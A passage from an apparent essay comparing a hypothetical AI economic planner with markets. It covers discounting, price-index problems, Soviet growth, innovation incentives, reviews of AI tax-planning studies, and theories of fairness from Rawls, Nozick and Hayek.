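Small differences in growth rates greatly change when the market would overtake the planner. The planner's lead would last about 80 years if it grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than the market, but 8 years if it grew a full point more slowly. A claim that a planner does better "in the long run" therefore depends on forecasting growth over several decades to within a tenth of a point, which nobody can do.

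### How much the future should count

The market's advantage comes late and lasts forever, so the verdict over all time depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future welfare loses weight. Call it δ, and write A for the planner's initial lead and B for the amount it loses each year. In year t the planner is ahead by A − Bt, and that difference has a weight of 1/(1 + δ)^t. Adding up all the years from now on gives

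((1 + δ) / δ) × (A − B / δ)

This is positive, meaning the planner outperforms the market over all time, only if the discount rate δ is greater than B / A, which is 0.00196 / 0.0785, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, welfare 40 years from now counts about 37% as much as welfare today.

Most economists who study the question prefer a lower rate. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed academics who had published on discounting, and 180 of them recommended a rate for welfare. The median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the most common answer was zero. All three favour the market, though the highest answer, 8%, would favour the planner by a wide margin.

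These rates are easy to confuse with the social discount rate, which applies to money. An extra pound does less good for people who are richer, so a growing economy has a reason to discount future money even if it gives future people's welfare full weight. A formula called the Ramsey rule combines the two reasons:

social discount rate = δ + η × g

where η is inequality aversion and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. With η at 1 and growth at 2%, a discount rate of 2.5% on welfare corresponds to 4.5% on money. The median expert in the survey recommended a social discount rate of 2%, and 92% were comfortable with something between 1% and 3%. Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics used 1.4%. William Nordhaus used 4.5%, which happens to be exactly the break-even figure, although he based it on what investments earn. The conversion is only rough, because Drupp and colleagues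 found that most experts don't follow the simple Ramsey rule when they recommend a rate.

The case for a discount rate of zero is that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about them. Frank Ramsey, for whom the rule is named, thought it indefensible to discount later enjoyments just because they come later. But a zero rate also has an odd consequence. Suppose a planner tripled everyone's consumption immediately, and the market grew faster by one hundredth of a percentage point a year. The market would overtake the planner after about 11,000 years, and with no discounting its infinite future would outweigh everything before that, which seems a poor reason to refuse to triple people's consumption now.

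A positive discount rate can also represent the chance that the comparison stops applying. If each year there is a 2.5% chance that a new system replaces both the planner and the market and removes any difference between them, the effect on the calculation is the same as a 2.5% discount rate. The two systems would then last 40 years on average. Someone who gives future people full weight could still choose the planner if they expected AI to transform the economy again within a generation.

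### Machines and loaves

All of this assumes that someone can measure growth. Adding up an economy's output requires prices, and different prices can give very different growth rates. Suppose an economy makes 10 machines and 100 loaves of bread in an early year, and 40 machines and 110 loaves in a later one. A machine costs 10 and a loaf costs 1 in the early year. By the later year, mass production has cut the price of a machine to 3, and a loaf still costs 1.

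- At early prices, output rises from 200 to 510, or 2.55 times.
- At late prices, output rises from 130 to 230, or 1.77 times.

Measured growth can differ depending on whether output is valued at early or late prices, even when both calculations are correct. Economists call this the index-number problem. Growth usually looks faster at early prices, because the goods whose output rises most tend to be the ones that become cheaper, and early prices give them more weight.

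The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the planner produced these results, while a market that started with the same 10 machines and 100 loaves ended with 25 machines and 170 loaves.

| Growth in output | Planner | Market |
|---|---|---|
| At early prices | 2.55 times | 2.10 times |
| At late prices | 1.77 times | 1.88 times |

Output grows faster under the planner when measured at early prices, but faster under the market when measured at late prices. Statisticians often compromise by multiplying each system's two growth figures and taking the square root, which gives 2.12 for the planner and 1.99 for the market. This is sensible for routine statistics, but someone who thinks bread should count for more could reasonably reject the result.

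### How fast the Soviet Union grew

This problem dominated the long argument over Soviet growth. For decades, Soviet statisticians valued output at 1926–27 prices. Machines were scarce and expensive in those years, before the industrialisation drive, so using those prices raised measured growth. The statisticians also valued many new products at the high prices of their first year in production, which raised measured growth further.

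In 1951, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron published a study that revalued Soviet machinery output at 1939 American prices. Output grew much more slowly on this measure than in the official figures. He also compared American machinery output at different years' prices, and found that between 1899 and 1939 it rose about fifteenfold at 1899 prices but only about doubled at 1939 prices. The choice of price year can therefore make growth in a fast-industrialising economy look spectacular even if nobody has falsified the data.

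In 1961, Abram Bergson published the best-known estimates of output for the whole Soviet economy. From 1928 to 1937, he found growth of nearly 12% a year at 1928 prices but only around 5% at 1937 prices. Over nine years, output almost tripled at the higher rate and rose by a little more than half at the lower one. Someone comparing Soviet planning with the market economies of the 1930s could therefore judge the same physical output extraordinary or merely good, depending on which year's prices they used.

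Much of the extra output was machines, steel and weapons. Bergson's figures show little or no rise in consumption per person between 1928 and 1937, although Robert Allen later estimated a substantial one. Soviet planners accepted low consumption in order to grow faster, the opposite of what the planner in the three-household example chose.

The strategy worked less well over time. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer calculated in 1995 that, adjusted for investment and workers' education, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world. Adding more machines of the same kind raises output by less and less, so an economy eventually needs better machines to keep growing.

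### Whose prices to use under a planner

Bergson at least had Soviet prices to work with, though he had to correct them for heavy taxes and subsidies before they were a useful guide to costs. If an AI planner replaced the market altogether, a statistician would have to find prices elsewhere.

One source of prices is the last market before the planner took over. These prices would be independent of the planner, but they would become less relevant every year, just as the prices of 1926–27 did. Another source is a foreign market, which Gerschenkron used. But American prices reflected what was scarce in America, and there would be no foreign market to use if every country had adopted a planner.

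The planner could also supply its own figures. A program that searches for the best plan calculates a shadow price for each good, which is how much the plan's score would rise with one more unit of that good. These prices are up to date and cover every good. But they depend on the objective somebody gave the planner, so an economy valued at shadow prices will tend to look good by the planner's standards. In the bread example, a planner that values a machine at 10 can report that output grew 2.55 times, while one that values it at 3 can report that output grew 1.77 times.

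Pigovian Max has less of a problem because it starts from market prices. Quantity Max still leaves households free to choose what they consume, so the prices of bread and shoes would carry some information about what people want, but machines and steel would have no such prices. An auditor could reduce the planner's discretion by fixing the valuation method before the planner starts and by publishing growth figures calculated at several sets of prices.

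### New goods

New goods cause a further problem because they have no earlier price. In 1978, for example, no statistic showed that the world lacked a Walkman, and Sony's surveys had found no demand for one. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. According to the Cosmos Institute, he launched the Walkman against the objections of the rest of the company.

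National output includes what people spend on a new product but leaves out most of what they gain from it. Suppose a million people buy a music player at 150, and sales would fall steadily to zero as the price rose to 450. These buyers would have paid 300 on average, so their average gain is 150. National output includes the 150 million they spend but omits the 150 million they gain.

As a remedy, John Hicks suggested in 1940 that statisticians treat the player as if it had been on sale the year before at 450, the price at which nobody would buy it, and count the launch as a fall in price from 450 to 150. They rarely do this, because they can infer very little about demand at 450 from sales at around 150. They are also often slow to record later price cuts. Mobile phones went on sale in the United States in 1983, but the official consumer price index didn't include them until 1998, after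 most of the early fall in price.

In 1996 a commission chaired by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that American statistics overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, including 0.6 points from new products and better quality. Overstating inflation means understating growth. If the market in the three-household example has 0.6 points of unmeasured growth and the planner has none, the actual gap between their growth rates is 0.8 points instead of 0.2, and the market overtakes the planner after about 10 years instead of 40.

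Measured output leaves out most of the benefit of inventing something, so a planner that scores itself on measured output has a reason to concentrate on existing products such as steel and bread. The 2026 simulation that the planner won had a similar weakness, since it counted "missed innovation" as a loss but gave both sides a fixed list of sectors. A planner could still produce new goods, and new goods can also do harm that isn't measured. Some students, for example, wished that nobody used TikTok.

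### Who gains from innovation

In 2004 Nordhaus used American data on profits and productivity from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of the technology they introduced. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell.

A defender of markets can point out that 98% is a very large share for the public, but the figure also suggests that markets leave valuable research undone. Suppose a project would cost 5 million and produce benefits of 100 million. An innovator who expects to keep 2.2% of the benefits would earn 2.2 million and lose money, so nobody does the research. The 2.2% is an average, and a drug company with a strong patent may keep far more, but the problem should be worst for basic research that anyone can copy.

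Private rewards can also be too high. A firm that brings out a slightly different headache pill may earn most of its profit by taking customers from another firm, which adds little for society. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, set out to separate these two effects among American companies. They measured how close firms were in technology, where one firm's research can help another, and in products, where that research can hurt a rival.

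Firms may all do more research when their industry has good prospects, so research and success can rise together without one causing the other. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which encourage research for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects. They found that research helped other firms much more than it hurt rivals, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. Small firms' research benefited others less because these firms tended to work in technical niches.

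Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to about 4. These ratios are much lower than Nordhaus's 2.2% would imply, mainly because Nordhaus included consumers' gains from falling prices, while the later studies measured the effect of an additional dollar of research on firms' output. Both approaches suggest that markets spend too little on research.

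This is a reason to subsidise research, and governments already do, partly through the tax incentives that Bloom and colleagues used in their study. An AI planner would have to choose better projects than those that existing grants and tax credits support.

### Inventions under socialism

Twentieth-century planners could also fund research that markets neglected, and the Soviet Union employed enormous numbers of scientists, but the results were poor. In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), the Hungarian economist János Kornai argued that capitalism produced every revolutionary product for civilian use, and that socialism produced new military products at most.

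"Every" is slightly too strong, since Soviet chemists led by Sergei Lebedev developed a synthetic rubber that went into large-scale production in 1932. But many products, from the photocopier to the personal computer, support the general claim. The richest countries were also capitalist, and rich countries tend to invent more, so some of the difference might have existed under any system.

Kornai thought socialist countries had plenty of inventors but did badly at turning inventions into products. One of his examples is Marcell Jánosi, a Hungarian engineer who designed a small floppy disk in a hard case in the 1970s. Officials saw little promise in it and let the patent lapse. Foreign companies later made fortunes from similar disks. In a market, Jánosi could have taken the idea to another investor or left to start a company.

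Shortages also reduced the need to improve products. East Germans waited years for a Trabant, a small car that changed little between 1964 and 1990. Its makers could sell every one they built, so they had no need to improve it. An AI planner that matched supply with demand would remove this cause of stagnation, and one that let firms keep some of their profits would restore part of the reward for improvement. Kornai's evidence is therefore stronger against Quantity Max than against Pigovian Max.

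Soviet planners did better with military technology, where they knew quite precisely what they wanted from a rocket and could compare their own with American ones. A planner may therefore innovate well when it has a serious rival and can specify the goal in advance, which nobody could have done for the Walkman.

Soviet planners could also copy foreign designs. The Lada, the most familiar Soviet car, began as a version of the Italian Fiat 124. A planned economy in one country can grow quickly by adopting what market economies elsewhere invent, which a planner for the whole world could not do. A single planned country's growth rate may therefore partly reflect the success of those markets.

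### What a planner could fund

Parson admits that past planned economies had a reputation for being dull and rigid, and he suggests several ways for Max to do better. The smallest changes are the price experiments that encourage firms to try new variations. Max could also reward firms for offering variety, on the grounds that people value having an option even when they don't use it. Parson expects this to produce improvements more like those in fashion and design than new technology.

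For larger advances, Max could do research itself by searching patents and scientific papers for promising combinations. It could also pay people to do research, through salaries, refunds of their costs or prizes. Prizes have an important advantage over patents, which keep prices high. A drug that costs 1 to make may sell for 100 while the patent lasts, and patients who would have paid 50 go without it. If the planner paid the inventor a prize instead, any factory could make the drug and sell it for about 1.

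To set the prize, the planner has to estimate what the invention is worth, which Parson thinks Max might be able to do. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed getting this information from a market instead. A government would auction the patent to judge its value from the bids. It would usually then pay the inventor more than the winning bid and let everyone use the invention, but occasionally it would sell the patent to the highest bidder, so that bidders had a reason to bid seriously. This would combine central funding with private judgement, and a human government could try it without AI.

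Parson also worries about relying on Max for ideas. If Max produced inventions and music in huge quantities, human creators might give up. He adds that people often create things because something annoys them, so a planner that quickly removed every annoyance might weaken the impulse to change society in larger ways.

### Many independent bets

The strongest argument for markets in innovation is that nobody can identify the best ideas in advance, so it helps to have many people try different ones. Suppose 50 inventors each have an independent 5% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If all 50 follow one theory that has a 5% chance of being right, that probability drops to 5%, at the same cost.

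A planner can spread its bets too. When the American government financed Covid vaccines in 2020, it backed several companies using three different technologies without knowing which would work. But a single decision-maker can't easily fund ideas that it considers bad. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this difference in 1986. Two investors, judging independently, might each approve 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. In a market, a project goes ahead if either investor approves it, while in a hierarchy both have to.

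| Share of projects that go ahead | Market | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects | 84% | 36% |
| Bad projects | 36% | 4% |

The market funds far more good projects than the hierarchy, and far more bad ones. It does better when failures do little harm and a success is worth a great deal, as with consumer gadgets. The hierarchy does better when one bad project could be disastrous, as with a nuclear reactor. An AI that judged projects more accurately would improve the hierarchy's results, but the market's investors could use it too. If they all followed its advice, their judgements would no longer be independent, and the market would lose much of its advantage.

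Some critics go further and claim that a planner couldn't discover new things at all. The Cosmos Institute retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner about a mother with a teething baby. She pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that quiets the child, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container. She had marbles in her kitchen and could have made the toy for under a dollar, but she hadn't thought of it. Kirzner uses the story to argue that having information is different from noticing what to do with it. The example may not help his side much, since an AI might be good at suggesting new uses for household objects.

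Martinelli makes a more general version of the argument in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*. He distinguishes reactive agents, which find ways to reach a given goal, from proactive agents, which generate new goals. Entrepreneurs are proactive, and he argues that neither AI nor public institutions can replace them, however advanced the technology becomes. But an AI told to find products that people would enjoy might have proposed a portable cassette player without generating a new goal. It is less clear that anyone would have let the AI spend Sony's money on the idea after seeing the survey results.

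Martinelli's argument also applies only to planners that abolish the market. Under Pigovian Max, an entrepreneur like Morita could still ignore his colleagues and launch the product, as long as he expected to keep enough of the profit to justify the risk. Max would have to leave successful entrepreneurs enough profit to cover the failures as well, and it can't directly observe how much that is. If it took every profit that looked excessive after a product succeeded, sensible risks would no longer be worth taking.

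### Growth as the wrong goal

Some economists think a planner should not be trying to grow a rich economy in the first place. Post-growth is a general name for the view that rich countries should stop pursuing growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give three reasons that post-growth scholars offer:

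- Economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials.
- Once people's needs are met, extra income does little for their wellbeing.
- Growth in rich countries has been slowing down anyway.

They want to replace maximising with satisficing, meaning that an economy should meet several minimum standards at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. Their guide is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner edge marks the least that people need, such as health, education and energy, and whose outer edge marks the most that the planet can bear. A good economy stays between the two, and doing very well on one standard doesn't make up for failing another.

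In the three-household example, suppose that a household needs 30 thousand a year and that the environment can support total consumption of 170 thousand. The market fails both tests, because its poorest household has 20 and its total is 180. The planner passes both at first, because its poorest household has 30 and its total is 165. But at 1.8% growth its total reaches 171 after two years, and it then fails the environmental test unless it finds ways to produce more with less damage. By this metric, a planner that held consumption constant would do better than either economy in the example. If the limit were 150, the planner would have to shrink the economy to pass, for example by reducing the richest household's consumption from 90 to 75.

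The empirical claims are disputed. Britain emitted about half as much greenhouse gas in 2023 as in 1990 while its economy grew much larger, but this figure excludes emissions from making the goods it imports. The evidence on income is less favourable to the post-growth view. In 2023 Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that happiness keeps rising with income for most Americans, even at high incomes. A given percentage rise in income goes with about the same gain in happiness for rich and poor, so an extra dollar matters less to richer people. This supports giving less weight to growth among the rich but doesn't show that it should get none.

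O'Neill and colleagues suggest that very advanced AI might do the calculations that critics say central planners can't, and help societies allocate resources by need instead of by price. The AI would present options for citizens to vote on. This proposal doesn't address the Walkman problem, though that matters less to people who think rich countries have enough gadgets. It matters more for clean energy and medicine, where even a shrinking economy would need new inventions.

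If a planner is pursuing a post-growth goal, a falling GDP could mean that it has succeeded or failed. Soviet output, for example, fell sharply in 1991 without anyone having planned it. To tell success from failure, somebody has to set the standards for "enough" and the environmental limits before the planner starts, and then check whether the economy met them. Otherwise, the planner could announce a post-growth goal after output had begun to fall and take undeserved credit for reaching it.

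## Measuring fairness

In an economy that has stopped growing, a household can get more only if another gets less, so people would probably argue more about whether their shares are fair. They may mean two different things by "fair". Some judge the shares by comparing what each household has. Others judge the procedure by asking how the households came to have it and whether anyone stole, cheated or used force. The three-household table has enough information to start judging the shares, but not the procedure, because it doesn't show how the richest household got its 120.

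### Equality and the worst off

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and it approaches 1 when one household in a large population has everything. To calculate it, add up the gaps between every pair of households, then divide by the number of households times their total consumption:

- Market: (20 + 80 + 100) / (3 × 180) ≈ 0.37
- Planner: (15 + 45 + 60) / (3 × 165) ≈ 0.24

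The planner's economy is clearly more equal. The best argument for caring about this holds even if nobody is short of food or heating. Large gaps let rich people buy political influence and can leave poorer people dependent on the goodwill of employers and landlords. Equal shares are also a natural starting point when nobody has a special claim, as when children divide a cake.

A planner could cut the Gini coefficient to 0.08 by destroying half of what the richest household has, which would help nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians can answer that the change makes things better in one respect and worse overall, but many people don't see how it is better in any respect.

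In a 1991 lecture, Parfit described an alternative that avoids the problem. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who would struggle to breathe just as much if nobody lived in the valley. The arithmetic resembles a total with inequality aversion, but the priority view gives the poorest person extra weight even after counting how much good the money does.

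John Rawls gave the worst off stronger priority in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or plans in life. Harsanyi had assumed that such people would think they had an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls thought they had no grounds for assuming any particular odds. Since they were choosing for their whole lives, he expected them to make the worst position as good as possible. His difference principle therefore permits inequalities only if they do the most for the worst-off group.

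By this standard the planner does better, 30 thousand to 20 thousand. It would also do better if it gave each household 21 thousand, even though the other two households would lose 118 thousand a year so that the poorest could gain 1 thousand. Rawls didn't expect such cases to arise in practice. Harsanyi still thought the reasoning was irrational, and remarked in 1975 that someone who always guarded against the worst possible outcome could never cross a street.

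Rawls also put basic liberties ahead of the difference principle, and in 2001 he rejected command economies because they violate those liberties. Quantity Max tells firms what to make, so it might fail his test before anyone compared 30 with 20, though Pigovian Max would have a better chance of passing.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) presents an early AI planner whose goal is a standard of fair shares. The planner controls only income tax and leaves trade to a market.

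The simulated economy is a grid on which four or ten AI agents gather wood and stone. They can sell these to each other in an auction, or use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Moving, gathering, trading and building all take effort. The agents learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to get as many coins as they can for as little effort as possible. The least skilled agents learned to gather materials and sell them, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, although nobody had programmed these roles.

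Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. The revenue goes back to all the agents in equal amounts. The planner can see prices and what each agent owns, but not how skilled each agent is.

The planner also learns by trial and error, which makes training unstable. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, each side faces a different problem whenever the other changes its behaviour. An agent that meets high taxes before it has learned to earn anything may stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first, then introduced taxes gradually, with rates that were close to random at first.

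In one version, the planner's reward was the product of equality and productivity:

(1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini) × total coins

where N is the number of agents. The fraction stretches the scale so that equality is 0 when one agent has everything, however few agents there are. In another version, the planner maximised a weighted sum of the agents' utilities that gave poorer agents more weight.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a free market without taxes, a simplified version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and a tax set by the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula. The formula calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision and nobody's choice affects anyone else, the planner and the Saez formula produced nearly the same taxes.

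In the gathering and building economy, the planner's score for equality times productivity was more than 12% above the Saez tax's with four agents and 8.6% above it with ten. On the weighted sum of utilities, it led by about 8% with four agents and 2% with ten. The free market always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. The planner's tax schedule was unusual, with the highest rates on middle incomes and low rates on either side. The best-paid agents learned to shift income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates, but the planner still scored higher.

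Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't change what other people earn, but in this economy it did. When the planner raised the rate on the second-highest bracket, which only the most skilled agent reached, that agent bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest agents earned less.

The comparison was fairly generous to the Saez tax. An ordinary statistical estimate of how incomes responded to tax gave 0.87, but Zheng and colleagues used about 3, the value that worked best in their search. However, they tested the planner in the same economy it had trained in. Planners trained in different versions of the economy chose quite different taxes, so a schedule that works in one could do badly in another. Zheng and colleagues say their results aren't ready for use as real policy.

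The ranking of the alternatives also depended on which of two reasonable metrics the researchers used. The Saez formula always beat the actual American tax on the weighted sum of utilities, but it often lost on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents.

### What the score leaves out

The same formula can rank the market and the planner in the three-household example.

| | Market | Planner |
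|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Equality | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Total consumption | 180 | 165 |
| Equality × total | 80 | 105 |

The planner wins easily, but with three households the score doesn't depend on how much the richest one consumes. It always equals twice the lowest consumption plus the middle one, which is 2 × 20 + 40 = 80 under the market and 2 × 30 + 45 = 105 under the planner. If the richest household consumes more, the total rises, but equality falls by just enough to cancel the gain. The market would still score 80 if its richest household consumed 1,200 instead of 120.

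With more people, the weights fall in even steps from 2 for the poorest to 0 for the richest. Multiplying equality by productivity therefore amounts to a priority rule based on people's rank, although it sounds like a compromise between fairness and output. Destroying the richest household's goods leaves the score unchanged, so the formula neither rewards nor penalises levelling down. The lack of a penalty should worry anyone who wants to give the formula to a powerful planner.

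### Newer tax planners

In 2025 and 2026, researchers built several successors. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) used the four-agent version of the AI Economist's world and reported that its planner produced clearly more equality than a standard learning method, at similar productivity. Most of the others replaced the small learning agents with language models.

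*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers. Each was a language model with a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who resents high taxes, and the workers' range of earning power matched American census data. Another copy of the model set the taxes. The metric divided each worker's utility by their income and summed the results, so poor workers counted for much more than rich ones.

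The AI's taxes scored 93% above the actual American rates. A schedule that the researchers found by systematically adjusting the rates, in place of the Saez formula, scored 114% above the American rates. The paper's abstract claims an improvement over Saez, but the Saez schedule did better in both of the paper's main comparisons. The AI still deserves some credit, because the search for the better schedule started from the AI's solution.

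*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also used language models, to simulate 50 households over ten years, and scored the results by multiplying equality by average wealth. Its AI planner did best in the long run. The free market came last throughout, with low productivity and unemployment above 10%, whereas in the AI Economist it had always been the most productive. The two programs are built on different assumptions. In the AI Economist, taxes mainly discourage work, while in *TaxAgent* prices and wages fall when households buy less than firms produce, so redistribution may help by keeping up spending. Neither result is good evidence about how productive a real economy without taxes would be.

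*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) probably reports the most informative of these experiments, because it gave the same planner different goals. The planner was a language model that could test policies in a simulation based on American data before choosing one. Mi and colleagues compared it with the same language model choosing without the simulation.

| Planner's goal | Taxes it chose | Effect on the goal | Effect on GDP |
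|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Lower and less progressive | GDP 8.9% higher | 8.9% higher |
| Social welfare | Higher and more progressive | Welfare 34.4% higher | 11.1% lower |

The planner did well at both goals by moving taxes in opposite directions, so knowing only that it improved on the alternative isn't enough to know whether it raised or cut taxes. The sizes of these effects are less reliable because they depend on how much people work when taxes change. The simulation's errors in predicting changes in a household's working hours were 94% as large as the normal variation in those changes, which is hardly better than assuming that every household changes by the average amount.

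### Desert

None of the scores based on equality and total wealth depends on who did the work. Many people think those who contribute more or try harder deserve more. If two sisters inherit equal halves of an orchard and only one picks her apples, few people would want to divide the harvest equally.

Judging whether the three households get what they deserve takes more information than the table contains. Suppose they work 10, 20 and 60 hours a week. The market incomes of 20, 40 and 120 then give all three the same hourly rate. The planner pays the poorest household twice as much per hour as the richest, which looks unfair to the people working 60 hours. If all three work 40 hours for the same incomes, the market looks unfair instead.

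At the end of the nineteenth century, the American economist John Bates Clark argued that a competitive market gives people what they deserve, because it pays each worker what that worker's labour adds to output. But this amount depends on many things besides the worker. If a thousand more people train as welders, an experienced welder's pay falls even though she works as well as before. The economist Frank Knight objected in 1923 that what people earn depends on inheritance and luck as well as effort, and that effort probably matters least.

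Hayek agreed that markets don't reward merit and thought they shouldn't. A planner that paid people for their effort would have to find out how hard they were trying. It could count hours, but it couldn't easily tell a slow worker from a lazy one, and the monitoring needed to do so might be worse than the unfairness it removed.

### Freedom from envy

Economists have another standard, which Duncan Foley introduced in 1967, that doesn't require anyone to judge merit. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. Each person compares the shares by their own preferences, so no one has to measure Ann's enjoyment against Ben's, which Robbins had considered unscientific.

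If only consumption counts, both economies in the example fail, because the poorest household would prefer the richest household's share. The result can change if each share also includes working hours. Someone with 20 thousand and a ten-hour week might not want to swap for 120 thousand and a sixty-hour week.

Giving everyone the same budget and letting them shop at the same prices reliably prevents envy, because anyone who preferred another person's basket could have bought it. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin based a theory of equality on this idea. He imagined shipwrecked people who divide up an island by auction, each bidding with an equal number of clamshells.

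### A planner that reproduces a market

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved in 1959 that when everyone in such a market has the same budget, the outcome maximizes the product of their utilities.

Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide 10 loaves and 30 cheeses. Ann gets 2 units of utility from a loaf and 1 from a cheese, and Ben gets 1 from a loaf and 2 from a cheese. A planner that maximises the product of their utilities gives Ann all the loaves and 5 cheeses, and gives Ben the other 25 cheeses. Ann's utility is then 25 and Ben's is 50, so the product is 1,250. Moving one cheese in either direction lowers it to 1,248.

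Now suppose Ann and Ben each get 100 in cash instead. If a loaf costs 8 and a cheese costs 4, Ann gets equal value for money from both goods, and Ben gets more from cheese. If Ann buys the 10 loaves and 5 cheeses, she spends exactly 100. Ben's 25 cheeses also cost 100, and nothing is left over. The market produces the same division as the planner, and neither Ann nor Ben would prefer the other's share.

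The general proof uses the planner's shadow prices. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm of a person's utility u rises by 1/u for each small extra unit of utility. At the best division, the shadow price of everything a person receives therefore equals

(extra utility from one more unit) / u

If doubling a basket always doubles its utility, then multiplying the quantity of each good by the extra utility from one more unit of it, and adding up the results, gives the basket's utility, u. The basket therefore costs u / u, or 1, at the planner's shadow prices. This is true for everyone, so everyone spends the same amount in the planner's solution, as they would in a market with equal budgets.

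The theorem assumes a fixed stock of goods that people can divide as finely as they like. It also assumes that nobody is big enough to influence prices, that money has no use except to buy these goods, and that people value mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes. Under these conditions, a planner with this aim can reproduce the outcome of a market with equal budgets but can't outperform it. Any advantage the planner has over a real market comes from the inequality of real budgets.

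The theorem assumes a fixed supply of loaves and cheeses, so it doesn't show that redistributing budgets would make the planner unnecessary. In a real economy, people earn most of their budgets by working, and equal budgets would weaken their reason to work. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed in 1974 that when people differ in productivity, an economy may have no outcome that is both efficient and free of envy.

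The idea works better when the goods already exist. Since 2013, the Wharton business school has given its students nearly equal budgets of invented money for choosing courses. The students report what they want, and a computer finds the prices and buys courses for them. It is hard to say whether this system is a market or a central planner.

### Nozick and the basketball player

Equal budgets combine a view about shares, that people should start equal, with a view about procedure, that they may then trade as they like. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the two soon conflict. He asked readers to imagine whatever distribution they think is fair. Then the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. A million people attend over the season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else.

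The distribution no longer matches the one that readers chose, but it is hard to say where the injustice came in. The fans were entitled to their money, and they preferred spending it on watching Chamberlain to spending it on anything else. People who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick concluded that maintaining a fixed pattern of shares requires constantly stopping people from using their shares as they want, or taking away the results afterwards.

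On Nozick's view, holdings are fair if people acquired them fairly and passed them on voluntarily. A planner can't outperform the market merely by changing the households' consumption from 20, 40 and 120 to 30, 45 and 90. If they got it fairly, the planner has treated the richest household unjustly, however much the change helps the others. A planner could still do better than a market by this standard by preventing more fraud and theft, even if the shares stayed the same.

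Thomas Nagel replied that Nozick's example assumes what it needs to prove. Nozick's readers chose a fair distribution, but they might have wanted people to hold their shares subject to tax. If the fans and Chamberlain know about the tax before they buy and sell tickets, it doesn't interfere with anything they were promised. G. A. Cohen pointed out that the fans' children never agreed to grow up in a society where some people are so much richer and more powerful than others. Nagel and Cohen seem right to weigh the harm of leaving large fortunes alone, but Nozick's point still holds that a planner committed to exact shares would have to intervene all the time. A planner that only set a minimum would intervene much less.

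Nozick's theory doesn't automatically justify existing markets. Much of the world's land and wealth was at some point acquired through conquest or slavery, and he accepted that justice requires putting such wrongs right. Where the history is too complicated to trace, he suggested that a rough rule might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, which is nearly the same rule that Rawls reached for different reasons.

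### Outcomes that nobody intended

In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), Hayek rejected the question of fair shares, arguing that only conduct can be just or unjust. A drought that ruins a farmer, for example, is not unjust. A market's results come from millions of decisions by people who had no idea what the overall pattern would be, so Hayek thought it made no sense to call that pattern just or unjust. He compared the market to a game, in which it makes sense to demand fair rules and honest players but not a particular winner.

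This argument defends markets against complaints about inequality, but it wouldn't defend a planner. Hayek admitted that many market outcomes would be very unjust if somebody had deliberately chosen them. Suppose a planner copied the market exactly and gave the households 20, 40 and 120. The poorest household would have someone to complain to, and the planner would need a reason for giving it 20. Anyone who accepts Hayek's argument therefore has to hold planners to a standard that doesn't apply to markets, even when the results are identical.

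The political theorist Raymond Plant disputed Hayek's exemption for markets. He argued that people are responsible for what they can foresee and prevent, as well as for what they intend. If a government knows that its property and tax laws will leave some people very poor, and it could change those laws at a reasonable cost, keeping them is a choice. Hayek could answer that nobody can foresee which people will do badly, and he did support a minimum income outside the market. But a government with an AI that could predict which families will be poor next year, and what it would cost to help them, couldn't call their poverty unforeseen.

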